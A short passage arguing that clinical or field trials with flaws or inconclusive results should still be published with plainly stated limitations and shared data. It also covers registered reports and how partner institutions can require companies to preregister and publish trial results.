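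Stricter reviewing could itself waste participants' contributions, because fewer results will be public if reviewers reject every trial with a flaw or an inconclusive result. It would be better to let authors report such trials but hold them strictly to claims the evidence supports. A trial that recruited too few people can still be worth publishing if the authors state this limitation plainly and make the data available for pooling with other trials. Journals and conferences could also review the plan before the trial and promise to publish the results whatever they are, an arrangement known as a registered report.

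None of this constrains a company that uses its own money and never submits a paper. But many companies need a hospital, school or county to supply participants. Before the trial begins, that partner can require the company to register the plan, publish the result by a fixed date, and leave a copy of the data with someone independent.
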